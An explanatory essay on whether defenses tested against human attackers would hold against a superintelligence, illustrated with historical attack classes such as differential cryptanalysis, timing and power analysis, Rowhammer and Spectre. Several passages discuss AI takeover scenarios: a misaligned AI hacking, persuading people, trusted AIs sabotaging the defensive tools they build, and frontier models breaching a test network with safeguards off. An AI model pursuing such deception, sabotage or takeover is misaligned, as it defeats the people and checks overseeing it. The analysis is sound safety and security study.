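# Why defenses built against human attackers may fail against a superintelligent adversary

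## What the objection claims and the security ideas behind it

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a proposal to make the world safer by speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves. Its strongest critics think it fails in the case that matters most, an attack by a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including planning attacks). People design and test defenses against attackers of roughly human ability who use kinds of attack that someone has already thought of. A superintelligence would not share those limits, and the designers could not predict what it would try. If the critics are right, a defense that has stopped every human attacker might still fail immediately against a superintelligence.

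Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He sorted defensive technology into four areas. Physical defense includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. Biological defense includes clean indoor air and fast vaccines. Cyber defense protects computers and the things they control, and information defense helps people recognize scams, falsehoods and manipulation. Buterin also set a political condition, which he restated in *d/acc* (2025). The tools should keep people safe without giving central authorities more power or relying on good people, or good AIs, being in charge. In the 2025 essay, he also considered how an AI might take over the world and matched a defense to each method. He proposed cyber defense against hacking, biological defense against a plague created by the AI, and information defense against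 its attempts to persuade people to trust it or distrust each other.

### The basic terms, with a door as the example

Suppose a testing laboratory has certified that a skilled locksmith with ordinary tools needs more than ten minutes to pick a front-door lock. Someone installs the lock on a door that opens outward, with its hinge pins on the street side.

The laboratory worked from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It assumed a burglar who wants to get in unnoticed, understands locks, carries picks and has less than ten minutes, so "secure" on the lock's packaging means "secure against that burglar". The *threat modeling* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attacking and the defending side.

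A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule. For example, if a factory cuts a batch of lock pins too loosely, someone may be able to get in without a key, which the rule forbids. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and someone may know about the loose pins for months without having one.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit before the maker knows of it or has a fix. Official glossaries define the term slightly differently. NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers only previously unknown flaws, while *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, also includes flaws that have no available fix. The wider definition is useful here because a defender can know about a weakness and still be exposed to it. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* notes that the flaw may lie in the design or in its implementation.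 Loose pins in a well-designed lock, for example, are a flaw in implementation.

An attack class is a family of attacks that break the same kind of assumption. Picking one lock and picking another of a different design belong to the same class, because both defeat the assumption that only the right key can line up the lock's pins. Knocking out the door's hinge pins belongs to a different class, because it defeats the unstated assumption that the door can open only on the side with the lock.

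The hinges are an unmodeled vulnerability, meaning a weakness in something the threat model leaves out. The laboratory would not find it by testing the lock, however long it continued. Even a correct proof that no pick can open the lock would not prevent a burglar from getting in by way of the hinges. What counts as unmodeled does change over time, though. After the first burglary of this kind, the next edition of the test will probably include the hinges. Security against human attackers has improved largely by learning from losses in this way, but d/acc's critics doubt that a first loss to a superintelligence would leave anyone in a position to learn.

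Buterin's three routes to takeover form a small threat model, and critics focused on what it might omit. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that the method a hostile superintelligence chose would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with". If so, rebutting individual plans would do little to rule out a takeover.

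### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs:

1. People design defenses against the attacks they can imagine.
2. Their imagination, and their testing, stop somewhere near the limits of human ability.
3. A superintelligence would search beyond those limits, faster than people can and along many lines at once.
4. So a defense's success against humans is weak evidence that it would succeed against a superintelligence.

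Cryptographers have long known that designers are poor judges of their own work. Charles Babbage remarked in 1864 that everyone even moderately acquainted with deciphering is convinced they can construct a cipher nobody else can read. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that they cannot break themselves. The inventor's mistake is to treat that failure as a sign that nobody else could break it. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, described making this mistake as a student in the early 1970s, when he devised a scheme that he thought would defeat government intelligence agencies. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking.

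Adding more testers does not help if they lack the skill. *Security in the Real World*, an essay on Schneier's website, says that a thousand random people who try out a product for a month can tell its maker whether it works, but not whether it is secure. Schneier's remedy is years of analysis by the best cryptographers around. The objection accepts that remedy for human opponents but adds that, compared with a superintelligence, the best cryptographers might be as unskilled as the thousand random people. This analogy probably holds better for some defenses than for others. A short cipher that experts have studied for decades may have far fewer undiscovered flaws than a national power grid.

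There are two fairly good replies to this. First, some defenses do not require anyone to list the attacks in advance. An air filter, for example, removes particles carrying a virus that nobody has sequenced. Second, testers no longer have to be human. The British government has used frontier AI systems to look for weaknesses in its own networks. A pilot planned to last four weeks grew into work on live systems that found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical, as Alexander Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Once defenders test with AI, their testing is limited by the ability of their best AI. The objection then depends on the gap between that system and the attacker's. Buterin challenges the objection most strongly on this point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), because he expects developers with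 such tools to remove the bugs before release.

It is easy to argue that a superintelligence would search quickly and in parallel, because existing AI agents already do both. It is much harder to establish that it would find things humans could not, and nobody can test this directly. Some writers argue that a weaker mind cannot consider all of a stronger mind's options, a condition they call cognitive uncontainability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled the relevant chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "We'd Lose", and in *Resources for Chapter 6* they describe trying to counter or contain a superintelligence as "a dicey affair". Gavin Runeblade, a commenter in the discussion that Kokotajlo opened, suspected that arguments over particular methods of attack are mostly a proxy for a disagreement about how much smarter than humans such an AI would be. That seems true of much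 of the debate.

The phrase "weak evidence" in the conclusion can be made exact. Assume that any defense able to stop a superintelligence would also stop humans. Let *q* be the share of inadequate defenses, the ones a superintelligence would break, that humans nevertheless fail to break. Then on learning that a defense has held against humans, one should update by

odds afterwards = odds before × 1/*q*.

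Someone who starts at even odds that the defense is good enough would end up about 83% confident after seeing the human record if *q* is 0.2, but only about 53% confident if *q* is 0.9. (These values of *q* are invented, and nobody knows the real one.) The critics in effect hold that *q* is close to one, meaning that nearly every defense a superintelligence could break already looks solid to people. Human testing would still be useful for rejecting defenses, since one that falls to humans would surely fall to a superintelligence too, but it could not certify the defenses that survive.

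The objection also does not require its premises to hold everywhere. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "many-to-one" problem in which the defender has to secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one. Several imperfect layers in front of the same target help the defender, because the attacker must get through all of them, but several separate routes to the same disaster help the attacker. Under the post's "single domain theorem", the whole defense fails if offense wins in just one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. For example, excellent biological defense would not prevent a takeover if a hostile AI could easily break into computer networks and control of those networks were enough.

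### More flaws, new kinds of flaw, and too little time

People who debate the objection often merge three claims about a superintelligence: that it would find more flaws of known kinds, that it would find new kinds nobody has thought of, and that it would leave defenders too little time to respond. Each claim could be true without the others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Finding more flaws of known kinds is a matter of speed and scale. The evidence to look for is how many flaws AI systems find in software that experts have already examined closely, and especially whether that number falls as flaws are fixed. If it falls toward zero, defenders with the same tools can eliminate nearly all of these flaws, but they can't if each stronger model finds many new ones in code already fixed with its predecessor's help. The numbers in late 2026 are large. Martin reported that Richard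 Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Horne said the danger is growing because attackers can now find old, tolerated weaknesses at scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

To show that an AI had found a new kind of flaw, someone would have to demonstrate an attack that breaks an assumption missing from existing threat models, as the hinges were missing from the laboratory's. A long chain of familiar flaws would not qualify, however ingenious. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the NCSC's finding that none of the weaknesses AI-assisted attackers were exploiting was new. This is evidence against the claim as a description of 2026, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, since those attackers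 were mostly running widely available hacking software on cheap open models.

A test with much stronger models shows how easy it is to confuse the first two claims. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. This is strong evidence that the newer models found more flaws. It is little evidence that they found new kinds of flaws, because a path the builders did not expect can still consist entirely of textbook flaws, and telling the difference would require examining the paths themselves.

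The claim about time compares how long attackers take to go from discovering a flaw to using it with how long defenders take to notice it, write a fix and install it. Defenders are often slow for reasons unrelated to AI. According to the NCSC's annual review, even hackers with links to foreign states often get in through flaws for which the victim has not installed an available fix. Attackers are getting faster, and the agency warned that a forgotten key which might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters more for the claim about time, because the test could not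 show whether alert defenders would have cut the attack short.

Two forecasts from the NCSC differ on whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage, but they look different distances ahead and could both be true. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the structural advantage, provided that they invest, because they own the systems and can monitor and change them.

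The remedies also differ. Defenders can counter a flood of familiar flaws by searching for them first. They can counter a fast attacker by automating their response or disconnecting systems they cannot fix in time. These measures do little against a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of, so the objection depends most on the claim that a superintelligence could find such flaws, although that claim has the least direct evidence. Speed alone could still be decisive, because a defender who foresaw every attack would lose if the fixes always arrived late.

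### What the question leaves out

The objection concerns a hostile AI that has to overcome a defense. It assumes that someone has built a superintelligence and that the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The likelihood of either assumption is a separate dispute.

A misaligned AI might also never need to attack anything. Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, the scenario Buterin was responding to, worries most about a deceptive superintelligence that its developer and the US government already trust. Demski added that in such a world AIs would produce the defensive technology, and they could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce poor versions of it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* raises the possibility that an AI gains control more slowly and without doing anything illegal, so that nobody has legal grounds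 to stop it.

Persuasion is a borderline case for the objection, because an AI that people trusted from the start can persuade them without overcoming a defense. The objection applies in full when an AI talks its way past people who have good tools for detecting manipulation.

Present-day crimes committed with AI tools can show what AI adds to an attacker's abilities, but they are a poor guide to what an AI pursuing its own goals would want, which a threat model also has to cover. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change what they want. That forecast is about people using AI, who mostly still want money, secrets or disruption and would like to avoid getting caught.

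## Kinds of attack that designers had not foreseen, 1974 to 2018

The closest available evidence on whether a superintelligence could find new kinds of attack is that human attackers have already found kinds that human designers had not foreseen. The six cases in this section range from a 1970s cipher for cash machines to the processors in almost every computer sold in the 2010s. In each case, competent engineers had decent reasons to trust what they had built or bought.

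### DES, and sixteen years of knowing first

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between a cash machine and the bank's computer. By about 1974 an IBM team had developed a cipher with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking agency. It became a national standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM published the whole algorithm but did not explain its design choices, so many people suspected a back door.

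DES encrypts a 64-bit block of text in sixteen rounds using a 56-bit secret key. Each round mixes part of the text with part of the key and passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes. For more than a decade, no published attack on the full cipher was faster than trying all 2⁵⁶ keys, about 72 quadrillion.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented a new class of attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encryptions of pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then tracks the difference through the cipher's rounds. Each round mixes the same key bits into both messages, so the key drops out of the difference. Some input differences to an S-box lead to particular output differences unusually often, and a pattern of differences that persists through enough rounds exposes parts of the key. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* reports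 breaking an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC, and describes attacks on versions with up to fifteen rounds that are faster than trying every key.

The full sixteen rounds held up, and Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why. Don Coppersmith had helped design the cipher, and he disclosed that IBM's team had known the technique as early as 1974 and had built the S-boxes to resist it. The best pattern left to an attacker survives two rounds with probability 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. The attack needs the pattern to last twelve rounds, so it has to survive six times in a row:

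(35/8192)⁶ ≈ 1 / (1.6 × 10¹⁴)

An attacker would therefore have to get someone who holds the secret key to encrypt roughly 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. The designers of DES had fixed the problem before anyone outside knew of it, so DES needed no repair.

Other ciphers did much worse. The programmer John Gilmore wrote in *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"* (1990), his report on the 1990 conference, that the technique had also beaten FEAL-8, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and versions of three other designs. An engineer who tested FEAL-8 against every published attack in the late 1980s could have called it secure in good faith, while people at IBM, and presumably at the NSA, already knew enough to break it.

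The DES case is probably the best historical match for the critics' picture of a more capable opponent, and outsiders got almost no useful warning. Academics had reverse-engineered several of the S-box rules as early as 1976, but many observers took IBM's silence about the rules as a sign of weakness. IBM kept silent because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers. After talks with the NSA, the team kept the technique secret to protect the American lead in cryptography. Walter Tuchman, one of the developers, recalled that they numbered the documents and locked them in safes, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*.

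The people who knew of the attack first used their knowledge to defend, and everyone who used DES benefited without knowing it. But although they were sixteen years ahead on that class of attack, they had only partly protected DES against the next, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed shortly before Coppersmith's article appeared. Linear cryptanalysis needs less text and lets the attacker use whatever messages they intercept. Coppersmith said that one of IBM's rules had helped against it, but that a stronger rule would have helped more and, as far as he could remember, the team had not used it.

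### Timing attacks, with small numbers

Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher's mathematics, but Paul Kocher, an American cryptographer, attacked the computers that did the calculations. He announced in *Timing cryptanalysis of RSA, DH, DSS* (1995) that he could find secret keys by measuring how long a machine took to process messages. He released an unfinished draft so that people could start protecting themselves.

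Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* mainly targeted RSA and Diffie-Hellman, encryption systems from the 1970s. People trusted these systems because breaking them seemed to require solving number problems that are infeasible at realistic sizes. Engineers knew that running times varied a little with the key, but intuition suggested, Kocher wrote, that this would reveal only a small amount of information. People had assumed that an attacker would learn nothing important beyond the messages themselves, and that assumption failed. When information escapes through a system's physical behavior, such as its timing or power use, rather than through its intended outputs, cryptographers call the leak a side channel.

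In a simplified example of the leak, a key is a string of binary digits that the computer handles one at a time, performing an extra multiplication only when the digit is 1. The multiplication takes 4 microseconds longer for some messages than for others, and an attacker who knows the design can work out which messages these are.

The attacker times many messages and sorts them into two piles by whether the multiplication would be slow or fast if it happened. If the digit is 1, the slow pile should average 4 microseconds more than the fast pile. If the digit is 0, the multiplication never took place, so the averages should be the same. The attacker guesses 1 if the gap is larger than 2 microseconds.

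All the computer's other steps add noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 microseconds, then with *n* messages in each pile the gap between the averages has a standard error of 20 × √(2/*n*):

| Messages in each pile | Standard error of the gap (microseconds) | Chance of reading the digit correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 53% |
| 200 | 2 | 84% |
| 800 | 1 | 98% |
| 3,200 | 0.5 | over 99.9% |

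One measurement per pile gives an answer hardly better than a coin toss, but a few thousand give a reliable one. The attacker can then reuse the same measurements for each later digit, without ever searching all the possible keys. Kocher got similar results on a real 120-MHz PC. With 250 measurements, his test picked the right guess over a wrong one about 88% of the time, slightly better than the 84% he had predicted. The attacker can also detect mistakes, because after a wrong digit the later timings stop matching the predictions.

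The weakness had existed for about two decades, roughly as long as RSA and Diffie-Hellman software. The obvious repair, adding random delays, works poorly because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, a delay averaging several seconds raised that number from a thousand to ten million, which he did not think was enough. Blinding works much better and requires only a few extra multiplications. The computer multiplies each message by a secret random number before the sensitive step and undoes the effect afterward, so the attacker can no longer tell which pile a message belongs in.

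### Power analysis of smart cards

DES had held up well in theory, but chips running it were less secure. In June 1998, Kocher announced in *Differential Power Analysis* (1998) that his company, Cryptography Research, had tried a new attack on a large number of smart cards and found all of them vulnerable. He did not believe that any card on the market was immune.

The power used by a card's chip varies slightly with the data it processes, and someone holding the card can measure the variation. Much as in the timing attack, the attacker sorts the measurements by a guess about the key, averages each group and checks whether the averages differ. *Differential Power Analysis*, the full 1999 paper by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, described a case where the effect of one bit was several times smaller than the background variation but still showed up clearly after averaging. The three had extracted keys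 from almost 50 products, and adequate measuring equipment cost less than $400.

Designers had assumed that chips would handle secrets in what Kocher and colleagues called "closed, reliable computing environments". That had been false for as long as chips had run ciphers, because transistors draw power when they switch, and the power draw can reveal the secrets. Kocher and colleagues blamed the division of labor. Cipher designers, programmers and hardware engineers did not review one another's work, so each group relied on unchecked assumptions about the others' parts. Formal reviews did not reliably catch the problem. Several vulnerable products had passed because the reviewers' methods for processing the power measurements were too crude. Some people in the American government had been thinking for years about related leaks through electromagnetic emissions, but their program, TEMPEST,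 was classified, so card makers could hardly learn much from it.

Repairs were slower and more expensive than those for timing attacks. Cryptography Research's *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis and Related Attacks* mentions a year and a half of work with card vendors. Shielding makes a device larger and more expensive, and noise only forces the attacker to take more measurements. Kocher and colleagues thought the only reliable solution was to accept that a chip leaks and design around it, for example by changing the key so often that an attacker never collects enough data about any one key.

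### Attacks that bring no code of their own

Attackers commonly took over a program by exploiting a flaw that let them insert instructions among its data and then make the program run them. To prevent this, Windows, Mac OS X, Linux and OpenBSD adopted a rule in the 2000s that a region of memory may accept new data or hold runnable code, but never both. Intel and AMD modified their processors to support the rule. Designers assumed that an attacker who could not bring in code could not do much.

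*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that an attacker doesn't need to supply any code. Programs already contain so much legitimate code that an attacker can assemble a new program from scraps of it, much as a kidnapper can make a ransom note from words cut out of a newspaper. The technique, known as return-oriented programming, still requires some other flaw to gain control of the program, but after that the attacker can carry out any computation.

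This weakness had existed as long as the rule, and it was less surprising than the others because hackers had been reusing existing code since at least 1997. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues guess that the industry adopted the rule anyway because the attacks shown by then had been fairly simple, or because people expected to be able to remove the most dangerous code. The group, which included Shacham, also acknowledged that attackers could already get around the rule by simpler means on most computers, so the full technique mattered in practice only on devices that blocked those means, such as one model of voting machine and the iPhone.

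Several early defenses against return-oriented programming looked for the "return" instructions it used, and they failed when researchers found a version that didn't need them. Roemer and colleagues recommended control-flow integrity, which restricts a running program to the paths its programmers intended. It addresses the hijacking itself rather than one way of exploiting it. It also slows programs down, but they expected many applications to tolerate the slowdown.

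### Rowhammer

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that in most memory on sale, repeatedly reading or writing one address could change data stored at others. Programmers assume that reading changes nothing and that writing changes only the address they write to. The cells of DRAM, the main memory in nearly all computers, hold small electric charges that leak away, so the hardware has to refresh them many times a second. Repeatedly opening one row of cells makes the neighboring rows leak faster, and some of their bits flip before the next refresh. The group found such errors in 110 of 129 modules (85%), including every one they tested from 2012 and 2013, and a program with no special privileges could cause them.

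The weakness was only a few years old. *RowHammer* (2016), a later summary of the research, dates the earliest vulnerable module to 2010, and the problem was growing because manufacturers kept packing cells closer together. They had been fighting this kind of interference since the first commercial DRAM chip, and Intel had applied for patents on the "row hammer" problem by 2012, but what an attacker could do with it came as a surprise. When Google researchers built a working attack from it in 2015, they suggested that vendors "may have considered rowhammer to be only a reliability issue", eWeek reported. Academic reviewers were also slow to see its importance. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, recalls that one conference rejected the original paper in 2013 and that two of six reviewers at the next one voted against it.

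Repairs for Rowhammer have a poor record. For machines already in use, the only practical measure was to refresh memory more often, which slows the machine and uses more energy. Manufacturers then added a tracker to DDR4 memory that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbors, and they called the new chips free of Rowhammer. Mutlu's group refuted this in 2020. The trackers could typically track only 4 to 28 rows, according to *Loaded Dice* (2026), and attackers have since defeated them on some DDR5 memory as well.

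Newer defenses against Rowhammer look better. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes two that the industry has standardized, one of which counts how often each memory row is activated, and *ρHammer* (2025) found no working attack on the DDR5 modules it covered. Graphics cards are less well protected. In *GPUThor* (2026), twelve years after the original Rowhammer paper, Lin, Qu and colleagues gained unauthorized privileges on an NVIDIA card even with error correction, the defense NVIDIA had recommended, switched on.

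### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by working ahead. If the next step depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, the processor predicts the outcome and continues, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Designers assumed that discarded work was harmless because it did not change the program's results.

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that when a processor discards work after a wrong prediction, the data that work touched stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory. Another program can find out what is there by timing its own reads. An attacker who can influence the predictions can therefore make a program expose secrets during steps that the processor later discards. Meltdown, announced at the same time, exploits a related shortcut, in which processors run instructions out of order. On vulnerable Intel chips,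 it let any program read the memory of the operating system's core.

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) traced the flaw it is named for back to at least 2010. Spectre affected Intel, AMD and ARM chips in billions of devices. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), written by a Google team that worked on the Chrome browser, said that top minds had overlooked such flaws for decades. Then more than one group found them at nearly the same time. Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, discovered Meltdown independently, and Project Zero's work also overlapped with the Spectre research.

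Meltdown was fairly easy to fix. KAISER, a defense designed for a different purpose, already existed and happened to block the attack. It removes nearly all of the operating system's memory from a program's view. *Fallout* (2019) describes a consensus that KAISER works if correctly implemented, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports almost no slowdown on chips with a suitable hardware feature.

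Spectre has been much harder to fix. Mcilroy and colleagues knew of no comprehensive software fix, so Chrome's developers stopped relying on the programming language to keep websites apart and put them in separate processes, which takes 10 to 13% more memory. Prout, Arcand and colleagues found in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) that the combined fixes could slow supercomputer workloads significantly. By the time of the survey *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), designers had shifted toward hardware fixes, which have tended to perform better.

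### Most of the breaks went around the mathematics

Of the six, only differential cryptanalysis attacked a cipher's mathematics, and DES had been designed to resist it. Kocher's timing attack did not make the number problem behind RSA any easier. In most of the other cases, the attacker exploited something left out of an abstraction, a simplified description that lets engineers ignore the details underneath. Cryptographers ignored the chip, programmers ignored the electric charge in memory cells, and processor designers ignored what discarded computations left in the cache.

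Mcilroy and colleagues give a precise version of this for processors. Let σ be the state of the machine as a program describes it, and let μ be the state of the actual hardware, including details such as what is in the cache. Many hardware states correspond to one program state, so there can be two, μ₁ and μ₂, with

R(μ₁) = R(μ₂) = σ,

where R is the function that translates hardware states into program states. A correct processor gives the same answers from either. It may take longer from μ₁ than from μ₂, though, and a program with a clock can then tell apart two states that are supposed to be identical. Most techniques for making processors faster work by letting hidden state affect speed, so this kind of leak comes with the speed. A proof about σ can be entirely correct and still miss it.

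This seems to support the critics' case more than broken ciphers would have. A working computer, unlike a cipher, has many layers, and few people understand more than one or two of them well. If unforeseen attacks come from gaps between specialties, as Kocher and colleagues believed, an opponent that understood every layer would have a large advantage.

On the other hand, each attack on a working system needed some kind of access. The power analysis Kocher demonstrated requires holding the smart card, and Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown require running code on the victim's machine. Return-oriented programming requires a separate flaw in the program, and timing attacks require good measurements of many operations. A defender who keeps a critical system simple and does not share its hardware with strangers removes many of these openings without having to foresee any particular attack.

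### How far the record supports the critics

The most serious problem with arguing from these cases is that they were selected because they were surprises. The list contains only defenses that humans broke and omits the many designs from the same years that nobody has broken. It therefore cannot be used to estimate *q*, the share of inadequate defenses that humans fail to break, just as a list of plane crashes cannot be used to estimate how safe flying is.

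In two of the cases, we know roughly how many products were tested. Kocher tried a large number of smart cards and all of them failed, and Kim's group tested 129 memory modules and 85% failed. So nearly all the products in those two markets were vulnerable to someone with one new idea, although they had looked fine to almost everyone. This is quite good evidence that *q* can be close to one for a whole class of product at a particular time. It does not show how common such classes are, since people remember smart cards and memory chips because they did so badly.

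Selection also hides some of the evidence for the critics' view. A list of published attacks leaves out those that their discoverers kept secret, as differential cryptanalysis was for sixteen years, and those that nobody has found yet.

Humans discovered every attack on the list, a fact that both sides of the argument can use. The list contains no attack that only a superhuman mind could find, and it could not contain one. But the list also shows that finding a new class of attack does not take superhuman ability, so a superintelligence would presumably do it at least as often as small research groups have.

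More modestly, the timing of the discoveries suggests that new classes of attack become findable once enough groundwork exists. A faster researcher would then find them first, perhaps by years, while systems were still unprotected. Several people were closing in on differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s. Coppersmith notes that Bert den Boer had used some of the ideas in 1988 and that Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Independent discoveries of Spectre and Meltdown also came close together, after a long period in which nobody had noticed the flaws.

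Several of the attacks were also hard to use. Breaking DES took 160 trillion chosen messages, and Lipp and colleagues point out that Spectre has to be tailored to the victim's software. A superintelligence would probably find the tailoring easy, since it takes skill and patience. But getting 160 trillion messages through somebody else's machine takes access and time, and greater intelligence would not reduce that number unless it led to a better attack.

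Many of the repairs held, and most of those removed something the whole class of attack depended on. Blinding hides the values the computer is working on from the attacker, and KAISER unmaps the memory that Meltdown would read. The repairs that failed, such as the DDR4 trackers and the defenses that watched for return instructions, stopped known attacks but left the underlying weakness in place. Defenders who can tell which kind of repair they have can better judge how it would do against a more capable attacker.

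Designers could make these repairs only because someone told them about the problem. Kocher published his timing attack early for this reason. The discoverers of Meltdown gave the makers of Windows, Linux and OS X time to prepare fixes before the announcement. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about their attack on graphics cards in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it quiet until late August. DES is the exception. The people who knew about the problem stayed silent, and the designers of FEAL built a cipher that others could already have broken. A hostile superintelligence would also have good reason to stay silent, so the good record of repairs is weaker evidence about such an opponent than the record of discoveries.

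## Defenses that do not depend on foreseeing the attack, 1949 to 2026

Engineers can design some defenses from the start to work as blinding does, by removing something that a whole class of attacks needs. If such a defense constrains attackers regardless of their intelligence, the critics' objection does not apply to it. But all these defenses hold only under certain conditions, and a superintelligence could attack those conditions instead.

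### A cipher that no amount of intelligence can break

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message it protects. The sender and receiver both hold a copy, combine each letter of the message with one letter of the key, and destroy the key after using it once. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that someone who intercepts the encrypted message, or ciphertext, learns nothing about its contents. The condition, which he called perfect secrecy, is

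P(message | ciphertext) = P(message)

for every possible message and ciphertext. In words, an eavesdropper should give each message the same probability after seeing the ciphertext as before.

Suppose a general will send one letter, A for attack or R for retreat, and the enemy already thinks an attack is 70% likely. The general picks a random key from 0 to 25 and moves the letter that many places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The enemy intercepts a K. An A becomes K if the key is 10, and an R becomes K if the key is 19. Both keys were equally likely, so

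P(A | K) = (0.7 × 1/26) / (0.7 × 1/26 + 0.3 × 1/26) = 0.7.

The enemy has learned nothing from the K. Trying all 26 keys does not help, because they turn K into every letter of the alphabet and nothing shows which letter is right. A superintelligence would still be only 70% sure, or as sure as any better guess had made it before the general sent the message.

The proof assumes a random key that only the two parties know and that they never reuse. A thief who copies the key can read everything. Suppose instead that the general reuses the key for a second message, and the enemy intercepts a B after the earlier K. Subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key, and only an A followed by an R gives the difference between K and B, so the enemy knows both messages for certain. During the Second World War the Soviet Union issued some pages of key twice, which allowed American codebreakers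 in the Venona project to read parts of many messages.

The proof also covers only secrecy. An enemy who doesn't know the key can still turn the general's order to attack into an order to retreat by shifting the ciphertext 17 places along the alphabet.

No cipher design can provide perfect secrecy without long keys. Shannon proved that every theoretically unbreakable cipher has the same requirements as the one-time pad, in work that began as a classified report in 1945, according to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Sending a gigabyte in perfect secrecy therefore requires first delivering a gigabyte of key in perfect secrecy.

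### Quantum keys and the detectors that received them

Quantum key distribution is meant to solve the delivery problem with physics. The sender encodes a random key in single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, which causes errors at the receiving end. The security proofs assume the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power, so intelligence should not help here either.

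In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues reported that they could obtain the whole secret key from two commercial quantum cryptography systems without causing the errors that normally reveal an eavesdropper. The security proofs had assumed that the receiver's detectors respond to single particles of light. Under bright light the real detectors behaved like ordinary light sensors instead, which let the eavesdropper control what they registered. The attack required no mistake in quantum theory or in the proofs.

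Physicists have since designed versions whose security proofs hold even if the eavesdropper operates the detectors. This rules out all detector attacks, but the proofs still depend on the sender's equipment working as described.

### Proofs that depend on a hard problem

Nearly all encryption in use has short keys, so it cannot offer perfect secrecy, and users settle for ciphers that would take too long to break. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, suggests calling a cipher computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least *N* operations, where *N* is very large. Nobody has proved that any such cipher meets this definition, because a proof would have to rule out every faster algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Cryptographers therefore prove a weaker claim, that anyone who could break the cipher could also solve a mathematical problem that people have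 long failed to solve efficiently.

A cipher that Michael Rabin published in 1979 shows how such a proof works. In a small example, the public key is 77, and the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. Suppose someone has a machine that reverses this step. They pick 9 at random, square it to get 81, and give the machine the remainder, 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave a remainder of 4 (2, 9, 68 and 75), and the machine's input doesn't reveal which one they picked. If it returns 2, they subtract 2 from 9 and get 7, which divides 77. If it returns 75, the difference from 9 is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Each attempt therefore has about a half chance of revealing the key's factors, and a few repetitions make success nearly certain. Breaking the cipher is therefore about as hard as factoring the key, which nobody has managed for a well-chosen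 key of many hundreds of digits.

The proof covers every method of recovering messages from ciphertexts, including methods no one has imagined. The designer only has to be right that factoring is hard, a question mathematicians have long studied in public. That assumption could still be wrong. In 1994 Peter Shor found a much faster way to factor, but it needs a large quantum computer. A superintelligence might find a fast method that runs on ordinary machines.

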